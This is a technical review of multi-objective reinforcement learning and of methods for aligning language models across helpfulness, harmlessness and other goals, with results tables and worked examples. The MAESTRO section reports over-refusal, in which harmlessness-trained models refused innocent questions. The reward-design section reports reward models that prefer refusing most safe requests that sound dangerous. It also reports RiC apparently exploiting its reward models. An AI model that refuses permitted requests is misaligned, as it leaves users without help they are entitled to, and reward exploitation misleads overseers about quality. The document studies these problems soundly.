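With a weight-conditioned policy, a developer can also look for points in the gaps by testing more weights, without further training. In a population, each new point requires more training, so the budget matters more. Liu and colleagues trained a hopping robot on two objectives with a budget of 1.5 million time steps and varied the number of initial policies. Six policies gave a hypervolume of 1.39, but eleven gave only 1.32 because each had less training. Doubling the budget with six policies raised the hypervolume to 1.45.

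The timing of gap-filling matters too. Shianifar and colleagues recommend a short phase near the end of training with little or no relabelling, which they say tightens the spacing without losing the new regions, but they give no figures. Hu and Luo's results are a reason for caution. The humanoid's hypervolume was about 51 when PA2D-MORL started filling gaps a third or half of the way through training, but 44.9 when it started four fifths of the way through, with sparsity about twice as high. PA2D-MORL changes policies differently, so a late phase might still work for relabelling.

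*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2026) first trains the best policy for each single objective, then traces the front from those extremes and adds policies where the front is sparse. This is meant to avoid the large amount of experience needed to evolve a population of policies.

### More than two objectives

| Method | Tasks with two objectives | Tasks with more |
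|---|---|---|
| PA2D-MORL | 6 | 1, with three |
| C-MORL | 3 | 7, with three to nine |
| CMDPI | 3 | 5, with three to six |
| Kubo and colleagues' simpler robot version | 6 | 2, with three |
| Hindsight preference replay | 6 | None |

The evidence that relabelling can extend a front while leaving it sparser therefore comes only from problems with two objectives. C-MORL has the broadest tests. Its running time grows linearly with the number of objectives if the number of policies and steps stays fixed, but covering the front equally well with more objectives would take far more policies. On a building-heating task with nine objectives, three competing methods, including PGMORL, exceeded the 100-hour time limit.

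More objectives can also require storing more policies. On the two-objective tasks, limiting C-MORL to 20 stored policies barely reduced its hypervolume. On a task with six objectives, its hypervolume was 3.67 with a limit of 200 policies but only 2.34 with a limit of 20.

The expected-utility results for six and nine objectives are less informative than they look because they leave out users who care about three or more objectives. Liu and colleagues tested weights in steps of 0.5, so every simulated user cared about either one objective or two equally. With nine objectives, that gives 45 weight vectors.

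Because of the same grid, Liu and colleagues calculated the hypervolume of each weight-conditioned method from at most 45 points, while C-MORL's could include every policy it had stored. That difference doesn't explain C-MORL's lead on the building task. With only 20 stored policies, its hypervolume was still 7.64, compared with 7.28 for Q-Pensieve, the better of the two weight-conditioned methods.

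## How can one language model serve many trade-offs?

Training a separate language model for every weight vector takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs and 102 hours on an A100 GPU to trace one front for two objectives with a 7-billion-parameter model. With the same spacing between weight vectors, three objectives would take 66 runs. SURF chooses the weight vectors better, but each one still needed its own model in the summarization test.

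Methods that need less compute either train one model per objective and combine the models afterwards, or train a single model that takes the objectives' weights as input. Most date from 2023 to early 2025. MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, builds on these methods.

### Averaging parameters

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed averaging the parameters of models trained on different objectives. If θ₁ lists the parameters of the helpful model and θ₂ those of the harmless one, a user who gives helpfulness weight w gets

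θ(w) = wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂.

Two training runs are then enough for every weight. Both models must have the same architecture and start from the same parameters, because parameters in the same position could otherwise play different roles in the two models.

Averaging is exact in the two-response example if the model's only parameter is the log-odds of the first response, ln(p/(1 − p)). With β = 0.1, training on the first objective alone gives log-odds of 10, and training on the second alone gives −10. At w = 0.75 the weighted average is 5, a probability of 0.993, the same as a separate run at that weight would give. A neural network's outputs depend on its parameters in a more complicated way, so the averages can fall below the front, as they did in deep-sea treasure.

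*Bone Soups* (2025) trains the starting models on skewed mixtures of the objectives and corrects for the skew when it merges them. If the mixtures are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), a user who wants (0.6, 0.4) would get three quarters of the first model and one quarter of the second, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Lee and colleagues found that the front could collapse with mixtures of 0.6 and 0.4, which the original paper recommended, so they used 0.7 and 0.3.

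### Mixing predictions

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), combines the models' predictions while they generate text. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and MOD averages the logarithms of these probabilities using the user's weights. The models must share a vocabulary, and all of them have to run for every token, so two objectives roughly double the computation for each response.

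The reason for averaging logarithms comes from the KL penalty. The best model for objective i gives response y a probability πᵢ(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β). Therefore

π₁(y)^w · π₂(y)^(1−w) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( (w·r₁(y) + (1 − w)·r₂(y)) / β ),

which is the best policy for weight w. If MOD could mix the probabilities of whole responses, it would match a separate training run at every weight, including the tendency of evenly spaced weights to give bunched results.

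But MOD mixes the models one token at a time, which can give a worse policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely before training. Two begin with "Yes" and have rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third begins with "Instead" and has rewards (1, 1). With β = 0.1, each single-objective model gives the third response half the time and the "Yes" response that its objective rewards the other half. The best policy for equal weights would give the third response 99% of the time. MOD starts with "Yes" half the time, because both models do, and both "Yes" responses satisfy only one objective. Its average reward is therefore (0.75, 0.75), compared with about (0.99, 0.99) for the best policy.

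### Putting the trade-off in the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a single language model to follow target scores. It scores every response in a dataset with each reward model, adds the scores to the prompt, and trains the language model to reproduce the response. RiC used about 10% of the GPU time of the paper's reinforcement learning baseline.

Users supply weights, which RiC has to convert into target scores. With two objectives, it requests the maximum score on any objective with a weight of at least 1/2, and a proportionally lower score on the other. If scores run from 0 to 10, weights of (0.7, 0.3) become a request for (10, 6). Equal weights become a request for (10, 10), which may be impossible when the objectives conflict. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, argue that this rule can't capture the different trade-offs between objectives,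 and point out that examples with high scores are scarce in the training data. In one summarization test, RiC had a higher hypervolume than Bone Soups, but *Bone Soups* reports that RiC followed the weights poorly and had only six points on its front.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weights themselves in the prompt. One training step of their method, MO-ODPO, works like this:

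1. Draw random weights, round them to one decimal place and add them to the prompt, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. Generate two responses.
3. Score both responses on each objective, without showing the weights to the reward models.
4. Label the response with the higher weighted sum as the better one, and update the model with DPO.

If the two responses score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the first wins when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.43, and the second wins below that. Pairs like this teach the model to respond to the weights. If one response dominates the other, it wins at every weight, and the pair only teaches the model to give better responses in general.

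With Google's PaLM 2 models, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of all the other methods tested except one, which averaged the parameters of DPO-trained specialists. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller set of parameters on LLaMA 2 and couldn't reproduce a wide front. They attribute this to their set-up, since MO-ODPO depends on a model whose responses already differ on both objectives.

### Building the weights into the network

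Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weights inside the network's layers. Panacea uses a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small correction to each layer. With m objectives, a layer's parameter matrix is

W(w) = W₀ + C + s · (w₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + wₘuₘvₘᵀ).

W₀ is the original matrix, C is a correction shared by every trade-off, and each uᵢvᵢᵀ is a correction for one objective. Panacea learns the scale s separately for each matrix, and fixing it in advance gave much worse fronts. At every training step, it draws random weights for the objectives, inserts them into the layers and improves the resulting model's weighted sum or Chebyshev score.

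Because the weights sum to one, W(w) is the weighted average of the matrices at the single-objective extremes. So Panacea also averages parameters, but it trains the averages directly, while Rewarded Soups trains only the extremes.

Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with Rewarded Soups on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. With reinforcement learning, Panacea's hypervolume was 915 and Rewarded Soups' was 517. With DPO, the two were nearly equal, at 0.322 and 0.319 (on a different scale). With ten objectives and supervised training, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12 and Rewarded Soups' was 0.01.

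Panacea also beat eleven separate training runs, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to learning shared across the objectives. But each separate run has to suit only one weight vector, so the separate runs may also have been poorly tuned. Lee and colleagues' own version of Panacea had a lower hypervolume on BeaverTails than Rewarded Soups.

A theorem guarantees that Panacea recovers the whole front if it can reach the best possible score at every weight vector and can represent every distribution of responses. Zhong and colleagues call these assumptions easy to satisfy. However, the first assumes most of what the theorem concludes, and Panacea may not meet it with only one small correction per objective in each layer.

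### Which weights should training use?

A model that takes weights as an input has to train on some sample of them. Researchers usually draw them from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive parameter per objective. Low parameters favour lopsided weights, high ones favour balanced weights, and parameters of 1 make all weight vectors equally likely. For two objectives:

| Dirichlet parameters | Draws that give both objectives at least 0.2 | Draws that give one objective more than 0.9 |
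|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 41% |
| (1, 1) | 60% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 96% | 0.2% |

Gupta and colleagues found that the best choice differed between their two datasets. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, low parameters produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On Reddit summaries, high parameters produced a model whose results stayed near a single point whatever the weights.

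In MAESTRO's experiments, balanced draws from the (5, 5) distribution suited harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness. Drawing from the (0.5, 0.5) distribution recovered it.

One likely reason is that balanced draws of the weights differ little from each other, so a model that doesn't adjust to the weights loses little reward. With lopsided draws, failing to adjust loses much more reward, but the model gets less training on compromises. Which problem is worse depends on the objectives and is hard to predict before training.

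### How MAESTRO changes the weights during training

MAESTRO writes the weights into the prompt in plain English, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a short description of each objective. An *adversary*, which here is just an update rule for the Dirichlet parameters, then shifts training towards weights where the model's weighted score is low. The parameters start at 1, and each round has four steps:

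1. *Sample weights.* Draw a weight vector for each of eight prompts and generate the responses.
2. *Score the responses.* Score each response on every objective, then convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 that roughly reflects its rank among the eight. The weighted sum of these numbers is R. The conversion stops an objective with large raw scores from dominating.
3. *Shift the distribution.* Make weights with below-average R more likely and those with above-average R less likely.
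4. *Update the model.* Draw new weights from the shifted distribution for 64 prompts. Train the model on the weighted sum of the raw scores, with a KL penalty.

For two objectives, the third step changes each Dirichlet parameter αᵢ to

αᵢ · exp(−ηgᵢ), where gᵢ is the average of (R − R̄) · (ln wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(α₁ + α₂)).

Here η is the step size, R̄ is the average of R, and ψ is the digamma function. When both parameters are 1, the second bracket equals ln wᵢ + 1.

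Suppose a batch has only four responses. Two have equal weights and R = 0.4. The other two have weights of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), both with R = 0.6. Then g is about −0.04 for both objectives, and with η = 0.1 both parameters rise from 1 to about 1.004, which makes balanced weights slightly more common. One pass through BeaverTails allows more than 400 updates, so these small shifts can add up.

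MAESTRO keeps the distribution's parameters between 0.001 and 100. Without an upper limit, the distribution could shrink to the single worst weight vector, and training would jump whenever a different vector became the worst.

### Fronts

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 7B, a model from 2023, on three datasets: BeaverTails, the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected (HH-RLHF), and Reddit summaries. They tested each method at eleven evenly spaced weights. These are the average hypervolumes over five random seeds, with the first two columns from BeaverTails:

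| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO clearly led on BeaverTails but effectively tied with Bone Soups on summaries. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest weighted score at any of the eleven weights was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups, the next best method. On summaries, MAESTRO's lowest score was worse than those of three of the other four methods, even though its adversary is meant to improve something close to this measure.

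There was little trade-off to learn on summaries. The two reward models ranked pairs of responses in the same order 44% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance, while those for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed 26% of the time. When Lee and colleagues used a different summary reward model, MAESTRO's results shrank to a single point, and even separate training runs gave only slightly different results. Before training, a developer can measure how often two reward models agree by using both to score responses from the starting model.

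On HH-RLHF, sampling with MAESTRO's adversary matched or beat all three fixed sampling distributions for both pairs of objectives. The improvement was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness but much larger for humour and helpfulness.

### New reward models and new objectives

To check whether the models had exploited errors in their reward models, Lee and colleagues rescored every method's harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that none of the methods had used. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets, but RiC's front collapsed. This suggests that RiC had learned to score well on particular reward models more than to achieve the goals those models were meant to measure.

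The test also exposed a fault in the HH-RLHF harmlessness reward model. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the trained models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model scored these refusals high, while the new one scored them low. Lee and colleagues therefore consider BeaverTails, where refusal is often the right response, the cleaner comparison.

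MAESTRO's training also carried over to objectives it hadn't included. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness produced results along most of a front for humour and helpfulness when only the prompt changed. With the same prompts, its results covered four to five times the range of the starting model's results. The experiment used only LLaMA 2, and a current model might follow such instructions much better without special training.

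### What the adversary doesn't aim for

MAESTRO's adversary selects weights with low weighted scores, but even a well-trained model can have low scores at some weights. In the five-assistant example, the best possible weighted sum is 9 when harmlessness has all the weight, 8 when helpfulness does, and 6.5 when the weights are equal. Even if a model gave every user the best available assistant, the adversary would keep selecting weights near 1/2, where the score could not improve. Regret-based methods avoid this by comparing each score with a bound on the best achievable score, but such bounds are hard to get for a language model.

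Lee and colleagues report that scores were much higher at the extremes than near the middle, and conclude that the adversary concentrates on compromises. That makes the humour result harder to explain, because a fixed distribution concentrated on balanced weights did worst there. Starting from a uniform distribution over weights may help, since the model can learn to follow the weights before the distribution narrows.

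The Dirichlet distribution also limits what the adversary can target. With two objectives, it can favour the middle, one side or both ends, but not two separate regions around 0.25 and 0.75. If the model performed poorly in both regions, the adversary could target them only by also covering everything in between.

The method does not encourage even spacing. The lowest score could be good even if most weights gave almost the same response. But a developer can test a trained MAESTRO model at many weights without retraining it. They could measure how far the results move between neighbouring weights and offer users the weights that give evenly spaced results, as SURF does with separately trained policies.

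There is also some evidence that the model only partly follows the objective weights it is given. If it ignored them, each of two objectives would have half the weight on average, while the KL penalty stayed at full strength. Dividing the penalty by the number of objectives, which would correct for that, improved the fronts. However, the smaller penalty also let the model drift further from its starting point, which may explain part of the gain.

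### When nobody has stated the weights

Users often can't express what they want as weights, so one solution is to let them choose from a few different models. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) used a method called HaM to train five policies jointly. The policies share most of the network, and each has its own final layer, or *head*, so storing five takes little more memory than storing one.

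HaM adjusts all the heads to maximize their combined hypervolume. Suppose two heads score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8). Each dominates an area of 0.24, and the two areas overlap by 0.09, so together they dominate 0.39. Two identical heads at (0.55, 0.55) would dominate only 0.30. Maximizing hypervolume therefore encourages the heads to differ, but it doesn't generally space them evenly. The scores measure how likely each head is to produce the responses in a dataset, with higher-reward responses counting for more, rather than the head's average reward.

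HaM's front dominated RiC's in all three tests on harmlessness and humour, but in only one of three on harmlessness and helpfulness. The fronts are also hard to interpret because Mukherjee and colleagues grouped 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted a separate point for each policy on each cluster. A single policy could appear to offer several trade-offs just because its scores differed between kinds of prompt, although no user could choose among those points.

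*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replaces weights with a library of ten *utility functions*, each of which turns a response's scores into a single number. The functions are small neural networks whose output always rises when any score rises. UC-MOA trains them to differ from one another as much as possible. Unlike a weighted sum, such a function can represent a user who needs each response to be both helpful and harmless.

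UC-MOA labels each training response with the function under which it ranks highest compared with other responses. For example, a response in the 60th percentile under function 1 and the 90th under function 2 gets the label 2. The language model learns to produce responses that match a label in the prompt, so it doesn't need to interpret numerical weights. It then generates new responses and trains on the good ones.

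At the time of use, UC-MOA can choose a function in two ways. Users can rate a few example responses, and UC-MOA picks the function whose values are closest to their ratings. Or they can give weights, which UC-MOA converts into target scores before picking the function with the highest value at that target. The second way is questionable because the functions needn't share a scale, so one that gives high values to everything could be chosen for almost any user. UC-MOA avoids this problem during training by comparing percentiles.

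In a small user study, twelve people compared UC-MOA with RiC on five prompts that called for humour and helpfulness, and preferred UC-MOA in 46 of 60 votes. But everyone rated the same five pairs of responses, so the result is weak evidence about other prompts. The study also didn't test whether UC-MOA can identify what an individual user wants. The paper's optimality theorem doesn't show that it can, because the theorem assumes that the model already maximizes every utility function in the library.

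### Selecting better training data

ParetoHqD changes the training data instead of the model's input. It keeps the examples on or near the front of a scored dataset, then picks the 100 that best match each weight vector. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the weights are (0.3, 0.7), it picks the examples closest to the line from (10, 10) through (3, 7). On this line, the shortfall from 10 on the first objective is always 7/3 of the shortfall on the second. Like Chebyshev scoring, this method can find examples on inward-bending parts of the front, which selection by weighted sum would miss.

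Training on only 100 examples risks overfitting, so ParetoHqD adds a second stage. Three of the models, one for each extreme and one for equal weights, generate new responses to 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the dataset. ParetoHqD then selects 50 of the new examples for each weight vector and trains each model further.

For harmlessness and helpfulness, ParetoHqD had a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for RiC. Only 7% of its responses were very short or highly repetitive, compared with 42% for RiC. The small, carefully selected dataset probably explains most of the improvement. In a control experiment, the rate after the first stage alone was 6.1% when Gu and colleagues chose the 100 examples by direction and 6.7% when they chose them by weighted sum. This result doesn't support their claim that weighted sums cause the high rates in other methods.

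Selecting the highest-scoring examples can also select ones that the reward models mistakenly scored too high. RiC, which also trains on scored responses, collapsed under new reward models in the MAESTRO experiments, so ParetoHqD should be tested the same way.

### Comparing the costs

The papers on MAESTRO, UC-MOA and ParetoHqD all report the GPU-hours needed to train LLaMA 2 7B for harmlessness and helpfulness or a similar assistant task:

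| Method | MAESTRO paper | UC-MOA paper | ParetoHqD paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 101.94 (11 runs) | 726.5 (10 runs) | 2,272.84 (5 runs) |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 69.5 | 923.68 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 20.3 | 132.47 |
| The paper's own method | 8.95 | 11.3 | 55.87 |

One separate run took about 9 hours in the first paper, 73 in the second and 455 in the third, so the hours aren't comparable between columns. Within the first column, MAESTRO took about as many hours as one separate run, and its plotted fronts matched or exceeded those of all eleven runs.

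The methods also differ in what they require to add another trade-off. For each new weight vector, ParetoHqD needs about 0.84 more GPU-hours over its two stages and another copy of the model. With MAESTRO, the user only has to change the percentages in the prompt.

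## Can reward design reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness?

Suppose an assistant receives both ordinary and dangerous requests. We score helpfulness as the share of ordinary requests it answers, and harmlessness as the share of dangerous ones it refuses. An assistant that can't tell the two types apart and refuses a fraction q of each scores (1 − q, q), so its front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as q goes from 0 to 1. An assistant that always tells them apart can answer every ordinary request and refuse every dangerous one, so it can score (1, 1) with no trade-off.

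Some researchers treat the conflict as inherent, so designers can only choose a compromise. Others think much of it comes from the data, reward models and training methods, which designers can change. The example suggests that both are partly right. Better judgement about which requests are dangerous moves the whole front outward, but clearer instructions for making a bomb will always be more useful to the person asking and more dangerous to everyone else. Some requests are also ambiguous because the assistant can't see who is asking. Worried parents and would-be poisoners can both ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

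### What the reward models learned

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* compares 54 reward models from two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. A third of them learned from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons, a third from their harmlessness comparisons, and a third from both. On each test, a reward model has to score the right response above a wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. These are some of the average results:

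| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer an answer when a safe request sounds dangerous | 6% | 91% | 64% |
| Prefer a refusal when a similar request really is dangerous | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| Prefer a refusal on a second set of dangerous requests | 96% | 0.2% | 42% |
| Pick the better answer to an ordinary request (easy) | 18% | 87% | 88% |
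| Pick the better answer when the worse one looks more helpful | 74% | 23% | 21% |

The mixed models lost the most on the second set of dangerous requests and on the tricky comparisons in the last row. On average across the helpfulness tests, they got right only 57% of the cases that at least one specialized model got right. For the harmlessness tests, the figure was 62%.

That measure is harsh, though, because in the first two rows one specialist nearly always prefers refusals and the other nearly always prefers answers, so between them they get almost everything right without much judgement. A model that can't tell safe requests from dangerous ones should score about 100 when the two rows are added together. The specialists score 104 and 103 and the mixed models score 150, so only the mixed models learned much about when to refuse these requests.

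Reward models trained for harmlessness scored 74% on the tricky comparisons, against 23% for those trained for helpfulness. The paper's explanation is that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. But the harmlessness models scored only 18% on the easy comparisons, far worse than guessing, so they seem to give low scores to the kind of answer that the helpfulness models score highly. That would also explain their better results on the tricky comparisons, where the attractive answer is the wrong one.

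The models prefer to refuse 94% of the safe requests that sound dangerous, which also suggests that the data causes part of the conflict. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons taught models what to avoid but not how to respond well. Better examples could fix that part of the conflict.

The team also looked for the conflict inside the networks by identifying the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons in only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

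They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed models. On harmlessness tests, the two specialists usually pushed the results in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests, there was almost no pattern. So the two goals seem to compete for the same neurons, at least on harmlessness, much as tasks compete for the single hidden unit in Hu, Xian and colleagues' linear network. If limited capacity is the cause, larger models should have less conflict, but the team didn't test any large ones.

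### Rewriting the prompts

Preference data can make a conflict look more inherent than it is. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* uses a dataset of 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries to train for quality and brevity. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs, so the two objectives favour opposite summaries there. But each pair has only two candidates, and a third summary could be both better and shorter.

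Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. When they sampled responses to purely dangerous requests, over 30% got the lowest of five marks for helpfulness, and drawing 64 samples instead of 16 didn't change that. A bare refusal can win such a comparison, so the model learns to refuse. Their method, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), changes the request:

1. Find prompts whose responses score badly on helpfulness.
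2. Use a language model to merge each one with a prompt of the other kind, in several versions. For instance, a request to break into a neighbour's wifi could become part of a longer question about securing a home network.
3. Sample responses to every version, and keep the versions that produce both safe and unsafe ones.
4. Choose the version with the widest gap in helpfulness score between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one.
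5. Train the model with DPO to prefer the first of those responses to the second.

The winning response now has to be safe *and* useful. With Llama 3 and two objectives, the results included:

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO (DPO with a margin for the other objective) | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| RSDPO-W (DPO on selected samples) | 94.0% | 70.1% |
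| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA dominated every other method in this experiment. With truthfulness as a third objective, it dominated all the alternatives in three of four cases (two models with two datasets each). In the fourth, plain DPO was slightly more helpful (72.9% against 72.5%).

However, the results include only one point per method. MORA reached a compromise beyond those of its competitors, which moved the frontier outward in one place. Nobody varied the weights, so we don't know whether MORA would also win for a developer who wanted the most helpful model possible. Huang and colleagues did vary the *amount* of rewritten data, from none to 5,000 examples. Helpfulness rose steadily to a win rate of about 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97% once they had added some. This is good evidence that the data matters, but it doesn't show how MORA performs at other trade-offs.

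Some of MORA's gain may come from fresh examples rather than merged prompts. MORA was trained on 5,856 new examples built from the model's own responses, while the competing methods used existing public examples. RSDPO-W is the fairest comparison in the table because it also picks its pairs from sampled responses. MORA beats it by 2.5 points on harmlessness and 9 on helpfulness.

### Rescaling the rewards

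Designers can also keep the data and change how training combines the rewards. The simplest change is to divide each reward by its standard deviation, so that the weights no longer depend on the rewards' units, as they did on the stretched front.

Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and harmlessness scores have one of 10. With equal weights, the rescaled total is

0.5 · r₁/2 + 0.5 · r₂/10 = 0.3 · (0.83r₁ + 0.17r₂).

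Training on this total gives the same best policy as training on the raw scores with weights of 0.83 and 0.17 and a KL penalty 3.3 times as strong. So rescaling makes the weights easier to interpret but doesn't move the front, because a developer could have reached the same policy without it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, rescale at every training step instead. Their P-GAPO method divides each objective's gradient by its own length before applying the weights:

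update = w₁ · g₁/‖g₁‖ + w₂ · g₂/‖g₂‖.

Multiplying a reward by ten makes its gradient ten times as long but leaves P-GAPO's update unchanged. Mistral-7B was trained at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives a short front. P-GAPO mostly beat the plain weighted sum at 0.4 and 0.6, but the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8, which a comparison at balanced weights alone would have missed.

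P-GAPO's weights also work differently from those in a weighted sum. Take a policy with one parameter θ and the objectives J₁ = −(θ − 1)² and J₂ = −(θ + 1)². With a weight of 0.6 on the first objective, the weighted sum is largest at θ = 0.2. Between −1 and 1 the two gradients point in opposite directions, so P-GAPO's update there is always 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and θ keeps rising until it reaches 1, the best policy for the first objective alone. Any weight above 0.5 on the first objective leads to the same policy. Real training stops early and has noisy gradients, which is probably why the four weights still gave four different results. The length of the training run can therefore help determine the trade-off.

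### Minimum thresholds

A developer may find it easier to ask for "as helpful as possible, with harmlessness of at least b" than to choose weights for the two objectives. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) applies this idea, the ε-constraint method, to language models. Its algorithm, MOPO, maximizes a primary objective while keeping the secondary ones above adjustable thresholds. Agnihotri reports that MOPO scales to models with billions of parameters and is robust to the choice of settings. The evidence includes a front of compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness, traced by varying the harmlessness threshold.

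One common way to enforce a threshold is to maximize

J₁(π) + λ · (J₂(π) − b)

and adjust λ during training. The multiplier λ rises while the second objective is below b and falls, to zero if necessary, while it is above. In effect, the designer picks the minimum and the training finds the weight.

This works only if the minimum is high enough. Safe RLHF (2023) uses a multiplier of this kind with a harmlessness threshold of 0. When Li and colleagues ran it on Mistral-7B, average harmlessness was already 1.78 at the start and rose only to 1.83, while helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02. They suspect that the weight on harmlessness dropped quickly because the model was already close to meeting the requirement.

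The average harmlessness score rose, but the share of harmless responses fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. A threshold on an average can't guarantee anything about individual responses. A developer who cares about the worst responses should set a limit on how often they occur.

### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues adjust the rewards as training goes on, a technique they call dynamic reward weighting. It has two versions. The first is for users who have already chosen weights. It multiplies the whole weighted sum by

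0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV),

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest saved version of the model added to the front. Progress therefore earns a larger reward.

Despite its name, this version only makes some updates bigger than others, without changing the ratio between the weights. GRPO, one of the algorithms used for training, normally divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, so a factor that multiplies all of them should cancel out. The reported gains with GRPO may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

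The second version does change the weights. After each batch, it multiplies the weight of objective i by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η and μ are settings and

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₘ),

and then rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long and points the same way as the others.

Their main experiments trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. With GRPO, the second version averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per answer, compared with 83.0% and 861 tokens for fixed equal weights, and was slightly clearer. These figures are averages over the undominated checkpoints saved during each run. The comparison covers only three sets of fixed weights, so it is much closer to a test at a few weights than to a full front.

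The update rule could give harmlessness too little weight. Suppose the gradients are (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−2, 2) for harmlessness. Their sum is (2, 2), so I is 8 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the rule shifts weight to helpfulness. It tends to reduce the weight on any objective that opposes the rest, which a designer would especially want to avoid for a safety objective. In the maths experiments, the weight on brevity fell from a third to about a fifth, but this did no damage because brevity was quick to learn.

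The closest test to safety used SafeSQL, where a model has to write database code that is both correct and secure against attack. Both versions of dynamic weighting produced better trade-offs than fixed weights. But with two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter maths answers were consistently less accurate, and dynamic weighting helped little. Dynamic weighting seems to speed up learning when the goals are compatible, but it can't do much about a conflict the model is unable to resolve.

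### Combining conflicting gradients

When the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness disagree, a training step that follows their weighted sum may improve one objective and damage the other. Three recent methods handle these steps differently.

**GAPO**, the version of Li and colleagues' method without user weights, is designed to improve both objectives at each step. Like MGDA, it finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, but it first divides each gradient by its length. With two objectives, the shortest average of these length-1 gradients always weights them equally, so GAPO is the same as P-GAPO with equal weights.

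For the gradients (4, 0) and (−2, 2), MGDA improves each objective at a rate of 1.6. GAPO's step is about (0.15, 0.35), which improves the first objective at a rate of 0.59 and the second at 0.41. Under GAPO, the objective with the longer gradient improves faster, which is useful if a long gradient means there is more left to learn.

On one set of safety prompts, GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, while MGDA scored 7.34 and 5.94. Training on helpfulness alone gave 9.52 and −11.77. GAPO also dominated MGDA on a second set of prompts. Each of these results is a single point, so only P-GAPO's results at four different weights give any information about the Pareto front.

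RACO starts from the weighted gradient g₀ and adds a correction that favours whichever objective would otherwise do worst. The correction's length is a fixed fraction c of g₀'s length. Its direction comes from a second set of weights, p, which the algorithm recalculates at each step.

The correction can give too much weight to the objective the user cares less about. If the user's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and p is (0.1, 0.9), the correction counts that objective nine times as heavily as the other. RACO therefore caps each pᵢ at the user's weight wᵢ. This changes p to (0.1, 0.2), so the less important objective counts only twice as heavily as the other.

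The convergence theorem limits how much RACO can improve on an ordinary weighted sum. Both methods converge to points where no small change would improve the plain weighted loss to first order. If both found the true optimum at every weight, they would trace the same front. RACO's advantage must therefore come from how it trains, either by converging faster or by reaching a better local solution.

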